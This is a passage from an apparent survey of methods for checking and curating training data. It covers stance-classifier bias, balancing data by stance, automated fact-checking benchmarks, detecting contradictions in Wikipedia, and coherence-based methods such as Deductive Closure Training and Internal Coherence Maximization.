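A classifier may respond to who is speaking instead of what the text asserts. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models saw each statement without a party name and then with the names of four parties. Adding the Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive. Adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. Human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements reacted only to these two parties, but the models also reacted to the centre-left Social Democrats.

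The stated author's nationality can have a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements and varied the stated author. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China". Agreement fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. The experiment measured whether models agreed with a statement, not how they classified its stance, so it mainly concerns curators who ask a model whether a text is right.

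Hiding the source would remove such cues, but the classifier sometimes needs them. "We stand for an objective immigration policy" could mean different things in the manifestos of the Greens and the Freedom Party.

Writing style can also affect the labels. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) sorted debate posts by readability and balanced the number of posts for and against in each group. One small model, Mistral, was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in easy posts than in the others. Dialect made little difference in their tests.

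Other errors make a whole collection look more neutral than it is. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three models with 7 billion parameters label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% were against it. One model labelled 27.9% of the tweets as against abortion and the other two labelled 43.9%, mostly because the models used the neutral label too often. Adding an instruction about safety and fairness lowered one model's figure from 43.9% to 37.1%. A curator who relied on these labels would think opinion in the collection was divided, when a clear majority of the tweets opposed abortion.

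All four tests used small or older models, so these effects may differ in size in current ones. But the tests are easy to repeat, and a curator could run the party-name test on a new classifier before using it.

### Filtering and balancing data by stance

The simplest use of stance labels is to remove texts that support a claim the curator considers false. To do this, the classifier must distinguish texts that endorse the claim from texts that only mention it. A page that reads "Many websites give 1931, but the archive record shows 1932" closely resembles the pages it corrects. If the classifier labels it as supporting 1931, the filter will delete the correction.

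Balancing keeps both sides but changes how much each counts. Ceron and colleagues' sample from Dolma 3, the main pretraining dataset of the open model OLMo 3, contained 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. To balance them, a curator could drop 44% of the left-leaning documents or count each right-leaning one 1.77 times. But when Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones and 59% of the left-leaning ones, so a dataset balanced using its labels might still lean left.

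It's also unclear how much this would change a model. Across the eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the models' stances, at 0.88 on average, but Ceron and colleagues stress that this doesn't show causation.

The evidence for balancing what a model reads when it answers a question is more direct. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection that models searched before answering 210 controversial questions. The answers shifted towards the side the documents favoured. Giving the models two documents for, two against and one neutral, along with an instruction to avoid bias, reduced the shift by 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment involved no training, and the instruction may account for part of the reduction.

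Balancing makes most sense for questions of value, such as whether the city should have built the bridge. If a newspaper owner publishes ninety columns in favour and residents write ten letters against, the difference reflects the owner's access to a printing press, and a model trained on the raw collection would learn the owner's view as the normal one. Weighting the sides equally keeps the number of texts from counting in a position's favour. The data still isn't neutral, because someone has to decide which positions count as sides. Ceron and colleagues don't argue for equal balance, because giving every opinion the same opportunity could mean giving it to apologies for Nazism.

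Balancing can do real damage on settled facts. If 99 pages gave the correct year for the bridge and one gave the wrong year, giving each side equal weight would raise the model's best probability for the wrong year from 1% to 50%. With the three texts that date the bridge, balancing happens to help, because it would lower the best probability for 1931 from two-thirds to one-half.

A curator has to decide whether a question is open before balancing the texts on each side. Yang and colleagues limit their method to questions on which no answer is universally accepted and evidence supports more than one position. The second condition matters more, because somebody rejects almost every fact, including the moon landing, so the first excludes few questions. Stance labels can't show whether evidence supports more than one position, because they record which side a text takes, not how good its evidence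 is.

Many disputes, like the one about lorries, also mix facts with value judgements. If one article contains both, a single weight for the whole article will balance the engineering claims as well as the value judgements.

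## Checking claims against outside evidence

The links in a claim graph can show that web page A and the archive record contradict each other about the bridge, but not which is right. To settle that, a program has to look for evidence outside the collection. Researchers call this automated fact-checking and have mostly developed it to help journalists, who can spend hours or days checking a single claim.

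### One claim, step by step

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes a program that picks claims to check, retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict and gives reasons for it.

Journalists choose to check claims whose truth the public would want to know. That rule suits a newsroom better than a training set, which should also be right about facts few people care about, such as when a bridge opened. The rule can also bias the data. Guo and colleagues cite research in which journalists trusted stories from male sources more, and so saw less need to verify them. A curator who can't check everything could start with the claims that other texts in the graph contradict, but would then miss falsehoods that no other text contradicts.

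A real claim shows how the other steps work. In November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." It is one of several thousand claims in AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of fact-checking organisations, and Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, use it as their example. An annotator broke the claim into three questions and answered them from the web. US emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict depends on how much of this a search finds:

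| What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The 2007 figure | not enough evidence |
| The 2007 and 2017 figures | supported |
| Only that carbon dioxide emissions rose in 2018 | refuted, on a strict reading |
| All three answers | conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |

The last row is the annotators' verdict. "Not enough evidence" means the search didn't find enough to settle the claim in the first row, which may well be true.

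Even the last verdict is debatable. If all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, emissions would have been about 6,690 million tonnes, still 9% below 2007. Someone who takes "previous years" to mean the whole period could call the claim supported.

The program's reasons let a curator audit the verdict, for instance by showing that it rejected 1932 because of pages A and B. But a correct verdict can come with reasons that people wouldn't give. In a small test reported in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), three models recognised most of ten recent false claims as false. GPT-5's reasoning matched people's 64.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7's 27.8% and Qwen3-32B's 11.8%.

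### Supported is weaker than true

Most fact-checking programs assume their source of evidence is reliable. Guo and colleagues point out that "veracity" then means coherence with what the program can retrieve from that source. They prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because the program often doesn't assess the evidence itself.

When a program checks the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 against the open web, it finds pages A and B and returns "supported". If it searches the city archive instead, it finds the 1932 record and returns "refuted". If it has only council minutes from 1950 onwards, it returns "not enough evidence". Each verdict correctly describes the evidence searched, so the curator largely determines the verdict by choosing the collection. Restricting the search to highly rated outlets would still leave the question of who rates them. Wikipedia,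 a common choice of collection, contradicts itself in places.

When a curator checks training data, a web search for the bridge's date may return page A, the page being checked, or page B, which copied it. The check then measures prevalence again. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in a fact-checking competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. For some claims, the evidence they gave competitors included journalists' own fact-checks of those claims.

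A checker can also look better than it is when human annotators rely on the same evidence it uses. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), the automatic checker VeriScore agreed with human annotators on 69% of claims, more than a rival method did. But the annotators had used VeriScore's search results as their main reference, which may explain the higher agreement, according to the paper.

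The choice of search queries also affects how much evidence the program finds. Akhtar and colleagues report a test on 20 claims in which searching for the claim itself turned up complete evidence for only six. Searching with model-written questions raised this to nine, and questions from human annotators raised it to 16. A longer list of queries, some based on the known answers, raised it to 19, but a curator wouldn't have those answers in advance.

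Something as simple as a login page can block access to evidence. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team in a 2026 competition on claims with images obtained 24.4% more text about the claims with a better tool for reading web pages.

### Results from the competitions

FEVER (2018), an early large benchmark, used claims that people had written for it and took all its evidence from Wikipedia. This made the task tidy but unlike a journalist's work. The annual competitions at the FEVER workshop have since moved to real claims and evidence from the web.

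In these competitions a correct verdict earns credit only if the program also retrieved adequate evidence. The best score was 63% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, but these figures don't show a trend, because the organisers changed the task each time. In 2024 they scored evidence by how closely its wording matched the annotators' evidence, which barely correlated with human ratings. In 2025 they had a language model judge the evidence, and they limited competitors to open models that could process each claim within a minute on one graphics processor. The 2026 claims came with images, and the winner used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's strongest models would probably do better on all three tasks.

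Despite the changes, systems continued to score poorly on claims labelled "not enough evidence". No system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on these claims in 2025, and the two leading teams scored 0 and 0.05 in 2026. People also rated a small sample of the 2025 systems' evidence, with about 200 ratings in all. Where they thought the evidence insufficient, the systems had still answered "refuted" 41% of the time and "supported" 30% of the time. This pattern is bad for curation because much of what a large collection asserts about small towns and minor events is barely documented elsewhere. A program that guesses "refuted" for such claims would delete texts because they are the only record of something.

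The claims are also an unrepresentative sample. Journalists mostly check statements that look suspicious, so annotators labelled 72% of the 2025 test claims and 78% of the 2026 ones as refuted. A program that answered "refuted" every time would get most of these verdicts right, but it would be useless on a training set, where most claims are presumably true.

The 2025 systems were also weak on numerical claims, averaging 0.16, compared with 0.30 on claims about events and properties. One of the three 2026 tasks in CheckThat!, a long-running series of fact-checking competitions, covers numerical and temporal claims, which would include the bridge's opening year. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) also describes a step in which a program looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim before searching for new evidence. This would save a curator a lot of money, since the same claims recur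 across a corpus, but one wrong verdict would then apply to every copy.

### Small checkers

A curator with billions of claims can't run a long web search and a large model for each one. Small checkers only judge whether a given document supports a given claim. One is MiniCheck, the model in the small pipeline described earlier, and FactCG is a successor with fewer than a billion parameters.

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of the supported claims in one of MiniCheck's training sets depended on a single relation between two things in the document. In real chatbot answers, the share was between 43% and 51%, and the rest required combining several relations. So they had GPT-4o turn documents into graphs of entities and relations, and write claims that depended on a chain of three or four relations. They then deleted one of those relations from the document to create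 a matching example in which the claim was unsupported. The resulting model, also called FactCG, was trained partly on these pairs and outperformed GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets with human labels.

FactCG splits a long document into chunks of about 550 tokens, scores the claim against each one separately and keeps the highest score. This is a limitation for pages that correct an error. If a page repeats the 1931 date at the top and corrects it several paragraphs later, the first chunk alone could make 1931 count as supported.

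The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. In November 2026 the best published model had 79.45%, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported 79.51% for a system that combines the answers of three models. Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells the system, and they describe the two results as statistically indistinguishable. Even when given the right document, the best checkers are wrong about one time in five. On long news articles, one version of FactCG scored 70.1%, ahead of the six single models with the highest averages.

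Some claims are much easier to check than others. When the two cheaper models in GauntletScore both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. These cases made up a fifth of the claims, and a curator could accept them without paying for the third model.

### Disagreement among human fact-checkers

All these scores treat human verdicts as the correct answers. Two political scientists, Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, criticized that practice in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They objected that fact-checkers choose statements without a systematic method, so a politician's share of "false" ratings may reflect which statements journalists happened to notice. They also objected to dividing one statement into several and to giving several statements a single verdict. Finally, they argued that many political statements are too ambiguous for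 a verdict, or concern causes and predictions that no available fact can settle.

Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that critics had misdescribed fact-checking, and that separate organisations largely reach the same verdicts. Uscinski answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth. His objection also applies to a claim graph in which pages A and B agree. Agreement among checkers is good evidence only if they reached their answers independently.

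The selection objection matters less for a program that checks every claim, but it applies fully to a curator who reuses journalists' published verdicts. Splitting and lumping also occur in claim extraction, where the number of claims a text is divided into can change its average score.

Measured agreement between fact-checkers depends on how finely a study distinguishes between their ratings. Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement, and when they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in between. A 2023 comparison of PolitiFact and Snopes by Sian Lee and colleagues found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims, after adjusting for minor differences between the ratings. That adjustment probably explains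 much of the difference between the two studies' findings.

A curator building a filter has to decide whether claims with middle ratings pass. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, collected 17,856 claims rated by PolitiFact, of which 20% were "half true", meaning partly accurate but missing important details or context. When they reduced the scale to two labels, they counted these as mostly true, which put 53% of the claims on the true side. Counting them as false would have reduced that share to 33%.

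Judges can disagree even when they have only two labels to choose from. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from chatbots' answers about news and politics. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and the specialists could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires.

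### How far frontier models agree

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, from July 2026, compares the verdicts of five models on 1,000 claims that users submitted to Lenz's fact-checking platform. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. At least two models disagreed on the verdict for 63% of the 997 usable claims. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot.

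Most of the disagreements behind the 63% figure were small. The models rated each claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false, and in 400 of the 632 disagreements the furthest-apart verdicts differed by only one step on that scale. The gap was at least two steps on 23% of all claims, and on 3% one model answered "true" and another "false". One claim in that 3% was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", which two models called false, two mostly true and one true. The verdict may depend on whether "illegal" requires a criminal penalty.

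The scale had no option for "not enough evidence". Lenz argues that a refusal is no use to someone who wants an answer, and that the models could express doubt in a confidence score from 1 to 10. The models gave a 9 or 10 in 76% of their answers. One claim was that a Turkish YouTuber had delayed a video because selling his home meant he moved sooner than planned. Two models answered "true", two "false" and one "mostly false", though they may not have been able to tell.

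Each of the five models did its own web searches, so the study can't separate disagreement about what the evidence means from differences in what each model found. Giving every model the same documents would separate the two. Some searches also led back to Lenz, and in 10 of the 5,000 runs a model cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim it was checking.

The confidence scores were more useful when combined. On the 451 claims where every model gave a confidence of at least 9, only 3% of the verdicts were two or more steps apart. A curator could accept these verdicts and send the rest for closer checking. But Lenz had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Five models that all found pages A and B would confidently agree on 1931, even if that date were wrong.

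### Why most rejected claims can be true

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and a checker is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike. It rejects 45 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Because true claims are so much more common, 95 of its 140 rejections, or 68%, are mistakes.

In general, if f is the share of false claims and a is the checker's accuracy, the share of rejected claims that are true is

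(1 − f)(1 − a) / [(1 − f)(1 − a) + fa].

If 1% of the claims were false, 92% of the checker's rejections would be mistakes, but only 4% would be if 72% of the claims were false, about the share in the 2025 competition. A checker that does very well on a benchmark with many false claims can therefore do badly on a training set with few.

In RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, annotators marked 15,102 claims as supported by their documents and 1,269 as unsupported. GauntletScore kept 84.9% of the supported claims and rejected 90.8% of the unsupported ones. It therefore rejected about 2,280 supported claims and 1,150 unsupported ones, so 66% of the claims it rejected were supported.

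The share of false claims can be lower than the 5% in the example. In NewsBench, an AI checker judged that the average share of false claims in an answer ranged from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The problem could therefore be worse than in the example for a curator who trains on model-written text. The share in text from the open web may be quite different.

Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that the AI checker had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of these apparent mistakes, the checker was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

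The filter in the example would still reduce the share of false claims from 5% to 0.6%, since only five of the 860 claims it keeps are false. Losing a tenth of the true claims might be acceptable if the losses were random, but the filter would probably discard a larger share of the true claims that few other sources record, such as the correct date of the bridge.

Dropping every page that has a rejected claim discards far more true claims than removing only the rejected claims. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and its errors are independent, dropping whole pages would lose 83% (1 − 0.9¹⁷) of pages that make 17 claims, all true.

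A second checker could reduce mistaken rejections. If its errors were independent of the first one's, and the curator rejected only the claims that both rejected, the curator would reject about 10 true claims and 40 false ones, and the share of rejections that were mistakes would fall from 68% to 19%. But checkers that search the same web tend to make the same errors. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two of its models agree on it. Compared with the strictest of those models on its own, it kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. This is a much smaller gain than independent errors would give.

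People could review the example's 140 rejected claims in a few weeks. But at the same rejection rate, the 27 billion claims estimated earlier for a pretraining corpus would produce about 3.8 billion rejections.

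## Finding contradictions and choosing a consistent set of claims

A program can find some errors without outside evidence, because two claims that contradict each other can't both be true. It then has to choose which claims to keep, and one common approach is to keep the set that fits together best.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. The paper calls an atomic claim corpus-level inconsistent if a set of documents in the same collection refutes it.

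E can contain several documents that contradict f only when combined. For example, one Wikipedia article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second placed that sentence in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated the inscription from the tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

A fact-checking program usually stops once it has found evidence for or against a claim. A program that looks for contradictions has to keep searching, and its search can never prove that there are none. For example, one Wikipedia page gave 1515 as the year of a French ducal title, and another gave a date 23 years earlier. A program that stopped at the first page would have marked that page's date as supported.

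Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia in up to ten steps, using what it has read to choose the next search. It can also look up how people with similar names differ, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be inconsistent.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 claims drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 were inconsistent, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The researchers treat this rate as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some inconsistent claims. Across the whole encyclopedia, the estimate would amount to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent claims.

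These contradictions also affect datasets for testing fact-checkers. In FEVEROUS, which takes its evidence from Wikipedia's text and tables, other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. A program that finds the contradicting article and answers "refuted" would be marked wrong.

Semnani and colleagues collected a larger set of inconsistencies, 54.7% of which were numerical. In 23% of the whole set, the two numbers differed by only one unit, and these were often years, such as 1931 and 1932.

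The false alarms mostly came from missing context. A mention of a Jonathan Browning born in 1859 seemed to contradict the article on the gunsmith Jonathan Browning, born in 1805, but it referred to the gunsmith's son. Two articles gave the modern value of a five-cent subway fare as $2 and $1.70, a difference that could be due to rounding. CLAIRE also sometimes flagged differences between two people's beliefs as contradictions about the facts. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compared Wikipedia tables with Wikidata, a closely linked database of facts, and also found real conflicts mixed with missing entries and facts from different dates.

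CLAIRE's AUROC was 75.1% on 478 test claims, which means it scores a random inconsistent claim above a random consistent one about three times in four. Guessing would give 50%. The test claims were harder to judge than those in ordinary text, because Semnani and colleagues had used a simpler filter to select claims that looked suspicious. The best version of CLAIRE used GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better.

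### What deleting the flagged claims would do

Deleting all 44 flagged claims would probably remove many true ones. People found no real contradiction for 21 of them, so most of those are probably true. The other 23 do conflict with something, but the conflict doesn't show which side is wrong. If the sampled claim is wrong in half of those 23 cases, and the 21 false alarms are all true, a curator would remove about 12 errors and 32 true claims.

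When the curator deletes the true side of a contradiction, the false side becomes harder to find. If the curator deletes the archive record's date of 1932, web pages A and B still give 1931 and nothing contradicts them, so a second search would find the collection consistent. Deleting both sides would avoid this, but would leave the collection with no date for the bridge.

People could review the flagged claims instead. Semnani and colleagues found that eight experienced Wikipedia editors identified 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than without it. Their hired annotators averaged 6.5 minutes per claim, so reviewing 44 claims would take about five hours. If claims were flagged at the same rate across English Wikipedia, reviewing them would take about 16 million hours.

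### Choosing the likeliest consistent set

A program can resolve contradictions by weighing the claims on each side. Suppose it has an estimated probability pᵢ that each claim i is true, perhaps from a fact-checking model, and has to accept or reject each one. If it treats the estimates as independent, the probability that all its decisions are right is the product of pᵢ for the accepted claims and 1 − pᵢ for the rejected ones.

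Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Subtracting ln(1 − pᵢ) for every claim, which changes every possible choice by the same amount, leaves

S = Σ ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)], summed over the accepted claims.

Each term is the log-odds that a claim is true, so it is positive if the claim is probably true and negative if it is probably false. Among the sets of claims with no contradictions, the program chooses the one with the highest S.

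In the bridge example, suppose the archive's claim that the bridge opened in 1932 has a probability of 0.8. Up to four false claims contradict it, each with a probability of 0.6: that the bridge opened in 1931, that its tenth anniversary was in 1941, that a mayor who left office in 1931 opened it, and that buses crossed it at Christmas 1931. These claims support one another.

| Accepted claims | Summed log-odds |
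|---|---|
| The true claim | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 |
| Three false claims | 3 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.216 |
| Four false claims | 4 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.622 |

The true claim outweighs three false claims combined but not four. Adding the weights counts the four false claims as separate evidence, even though someone who believed 1931 could have worked out the anniversary from it. Copied pages cause the same problem.

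Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a method that changes the probabilities instead of rejecting claims. Probabilities of 0.8 for 1932 and 0.6 for 1931 are incoherent, because the bridge can't have opened in both years and the two add up to 1.4. The method looks for the coherent probabilities p that are closest to the original estimates q. One measure of distance that Hess and Levine consider is

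p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

added up over all the estimates. When several estimates concern the same event, this measure averages their log-odds. Four estimates of 0.6 therefore give 0.6, whereas adding up their log-odds would give 0.84.

Suppose the false claims about the bridge are all true if it opened in 1931 and all false otherwise, which makes them repeated estimates of one event. The method then gives 1932 a probability of 51% when there are three false claims and 49% when there are four. The fourth false claim still changes which year is favored, but both results are close to a tie. A curator could use these probabilities to give the two years nearly equal weight, instead of deleting one because of a single extra claim.

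The best set is also hard to compute. With 30 claims there are more than a billion ways to accept or reject them, so a program for a large graph has to look for a good set rather than the best one, or split the graph into small pieces.

### Argumentation frameworks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a different kind of rule in 1995. His argumentation frameworks represent arguments as nodes and attacks between them as arrows, with no probabilities. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member.

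The most cautious version first accepts every argument that no argument attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

If the claims for 1931 and 1932 attack each other, the cautious rule leaves both undecided. A more permissive rule finds two acceptable sets, one for each year. Suppose a new page shows that page A took its date, 1931, from a misprinted postcard. If nothing attacks the new page's claim, the cautious rule accepts that claim, rejects 1931 and accepts 1932.

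Under this rule, it makes no difference whether one page or a thousand give 1931. However, a single false attack that nobody has answered can defeat a well-supported claim. If the page about the postcard were a hoax, the rule would still accept it. The rule works best where people reply to one another, as in a debate, but much of a training set consists of pages whose errors nobody has answered.

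### Deductive Closure Training

A model that has learned that a bridge opened in 1932 may still generate the claim that people drove across it in 1931. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to fix this by training a model on what its claims imply. Their method links claims, selects a consistent set and trains the model on that set, but they tested it only on a small scale and with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

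1. The researchers start with seed claims, which come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. The model writes further claims that each seed implies or contradicts. It can then check these links again and discard doubtful ones.
3. The model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the labels "true" and "false".
4. A program picks the most probable consistent combination. If it accepts a seed, it has to accept everything the seed implies and reject everything that contradicts it. It always accepts seeds from a trusted source.
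5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the accepted claims. For tests of fact-checking, they also train it to label the rejected claims as false.

Suppose the model writes the seed "The bridge opened in 1931" and gives it a probability of 0.6. It also writes an implication, "The bridge was open by the end of 1931", at 0.6, and a contradiction, "The bridge opened in 1932", at 0.8. Accepting the seed and the implication and rejecting the contradiction gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072. Rejecting the seed and accepting the other two gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192, which is higher, so the program rejects the seed.

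But the two accepted claims also contradict each other. The program misses this because it compares each new claim only with the seed. A full claim graph would link the two claims.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Llama 2 labelled 71.7% of them correctly before training and 83.5% after training on claims it had generated. Training without the consistency step gave 77.5%, and training only on seeds that the model rated as likely to be true gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method. On pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, the model labelled both true 34.4% of the time before training and 19.2% afterwards.

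Another test concerned reversed facts. Models trained on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't name Karen Lawrence's child. Models answered 2.2% of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after Deductive Closure Training. The gain was much smaller for descriptions of people, where scores rose from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other.

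A third test, MQuAKE, used questions that required combining new information with information the model had already learned. When the model had to learn ten new facts, the best version of the method got 41.7% of the questions right, compared with 0.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 15.4% and 4.1%.

The new facts in MQuAKE are deliberately false, so this test also shows that the method can spread the consequences of a falsehood. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to train a model on a consistent set of false claims. Many of the implications were also only guesses. When one false fact linked the American Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model generated the claim that he was born in Finland. In a hand-checked sample from this test, only 30% to 36% of the implications followed strictly.

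Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version, without the consistency step, improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The answers in the related seeds must be right with at least some probability p\*, and seeing a right one must multiply the model's chance of a correct answer by at least 1/p\* on average. Suppose that chance starts at 50%. If 80% of the seeds are right, it has to rise to 62.5%. If only 40% are right, it would have to rise to 125%, which is impossible, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Consistency can therefore improve a model that is already mostly right about a subject, but there is no such assurance where the model is mostly wrong.

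### Why a consistent set can still be false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes the view that a claim is true because it belongs to a coherent system from the weaker view that coherence only justifies believing the claim. Most modern coherentists hold the weaker view, and a curator needs nothing stronger. But this view is useful for choosing training data only if coherent claims are more likely to be true.

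The main objection to choosing claims by coherence is that many incompatible sets of claims can be equally coherent. "The bridge opened in 1931 and celebrated its tenth anniversary in 1941" is as coherent as "The bridge opened in 1932 and celebrated its tenth anniversary in 1942." Even a wholly fictional set of claims can be coherent, such as a careful novelist's description of an invented town.

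Coherentists reply that agreement between independent witnesses is evidence, even when no single witness is very reliable. Olsson (2002) notes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that people often have to rely on sources that aren't very trustworthy, and find their reports credible when they agree. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith.

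Suppose that each witness names the criminal 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If k independent witnesses all name Smith, the probability that he did it is

0.3ᵏ / [0.3ᵏ + 9 × (0.7/9)ᵏ].

This comes to 30% for one witness, 62% for two and 86% for three. Agreement is strong evidence because witnesses who are wrong would rarely pick the same innocent person.

The reply is right, but it depends on conditions that web pages often don't meet. The probability stays at 30% if the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, and at 10% if all three are guessing. If wrong witnesses all tend to name the same unpopular neighbour, agreement between witnesses is much weaker evidence of who did it. Popular misconceptions are like this, because people who are wrong about the effects of smashing a mirror tend to be wrong in the same way.

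Coherence within a single source is even weaker evidence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) tested a language model on making computer programs run faster.

In the paper's tests, the model's changes worked 72% of the time, but its explanations of why they worked were right only 41% of the time. In one case, it gave a coherent but wrong explanation, attributing a program's speedup to faster access to stored data even though the measurement that should have changed stayed flat.

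### Internal Coherence Maximization

Later researchers have used coherence to label claims as true or false without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another, without writing out implications.

The method gives a labelled dataset D the score

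U(D) = α P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P, the model predicts each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels, and the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. I is the number of logical inconsistencies, such as two different answers to one question that both have the label "true". α sets the balance between P and I.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. The program then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, especially early on, so it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

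On TruthfulQA, a model fine-tuned on these labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels and 81.9% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. On solutions to school maths problems, the method also came within about a point of the correct labels. Wen and colleagues then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

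Logical consistency contributed less to this than the method's name suggests. Removing it made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The consistency requirement mainly stops the program from giving every example the same label, which almost always happened without it when the task was to compare two answers. Most of the success came from the model's ability to predict the labels, and so from what it had learned in pretraining.

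Consistency rules alone often can't determine whether a set of labels or its opposite is correct. Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, but so is labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. The program selects the sensible labels because the pretrained model already has a concept of harmlessness.

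The method fails when the model hasn't already learned the idea behind the labels. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's labels were no better than guesses, since nothing in its training connected the sun with good poetry.

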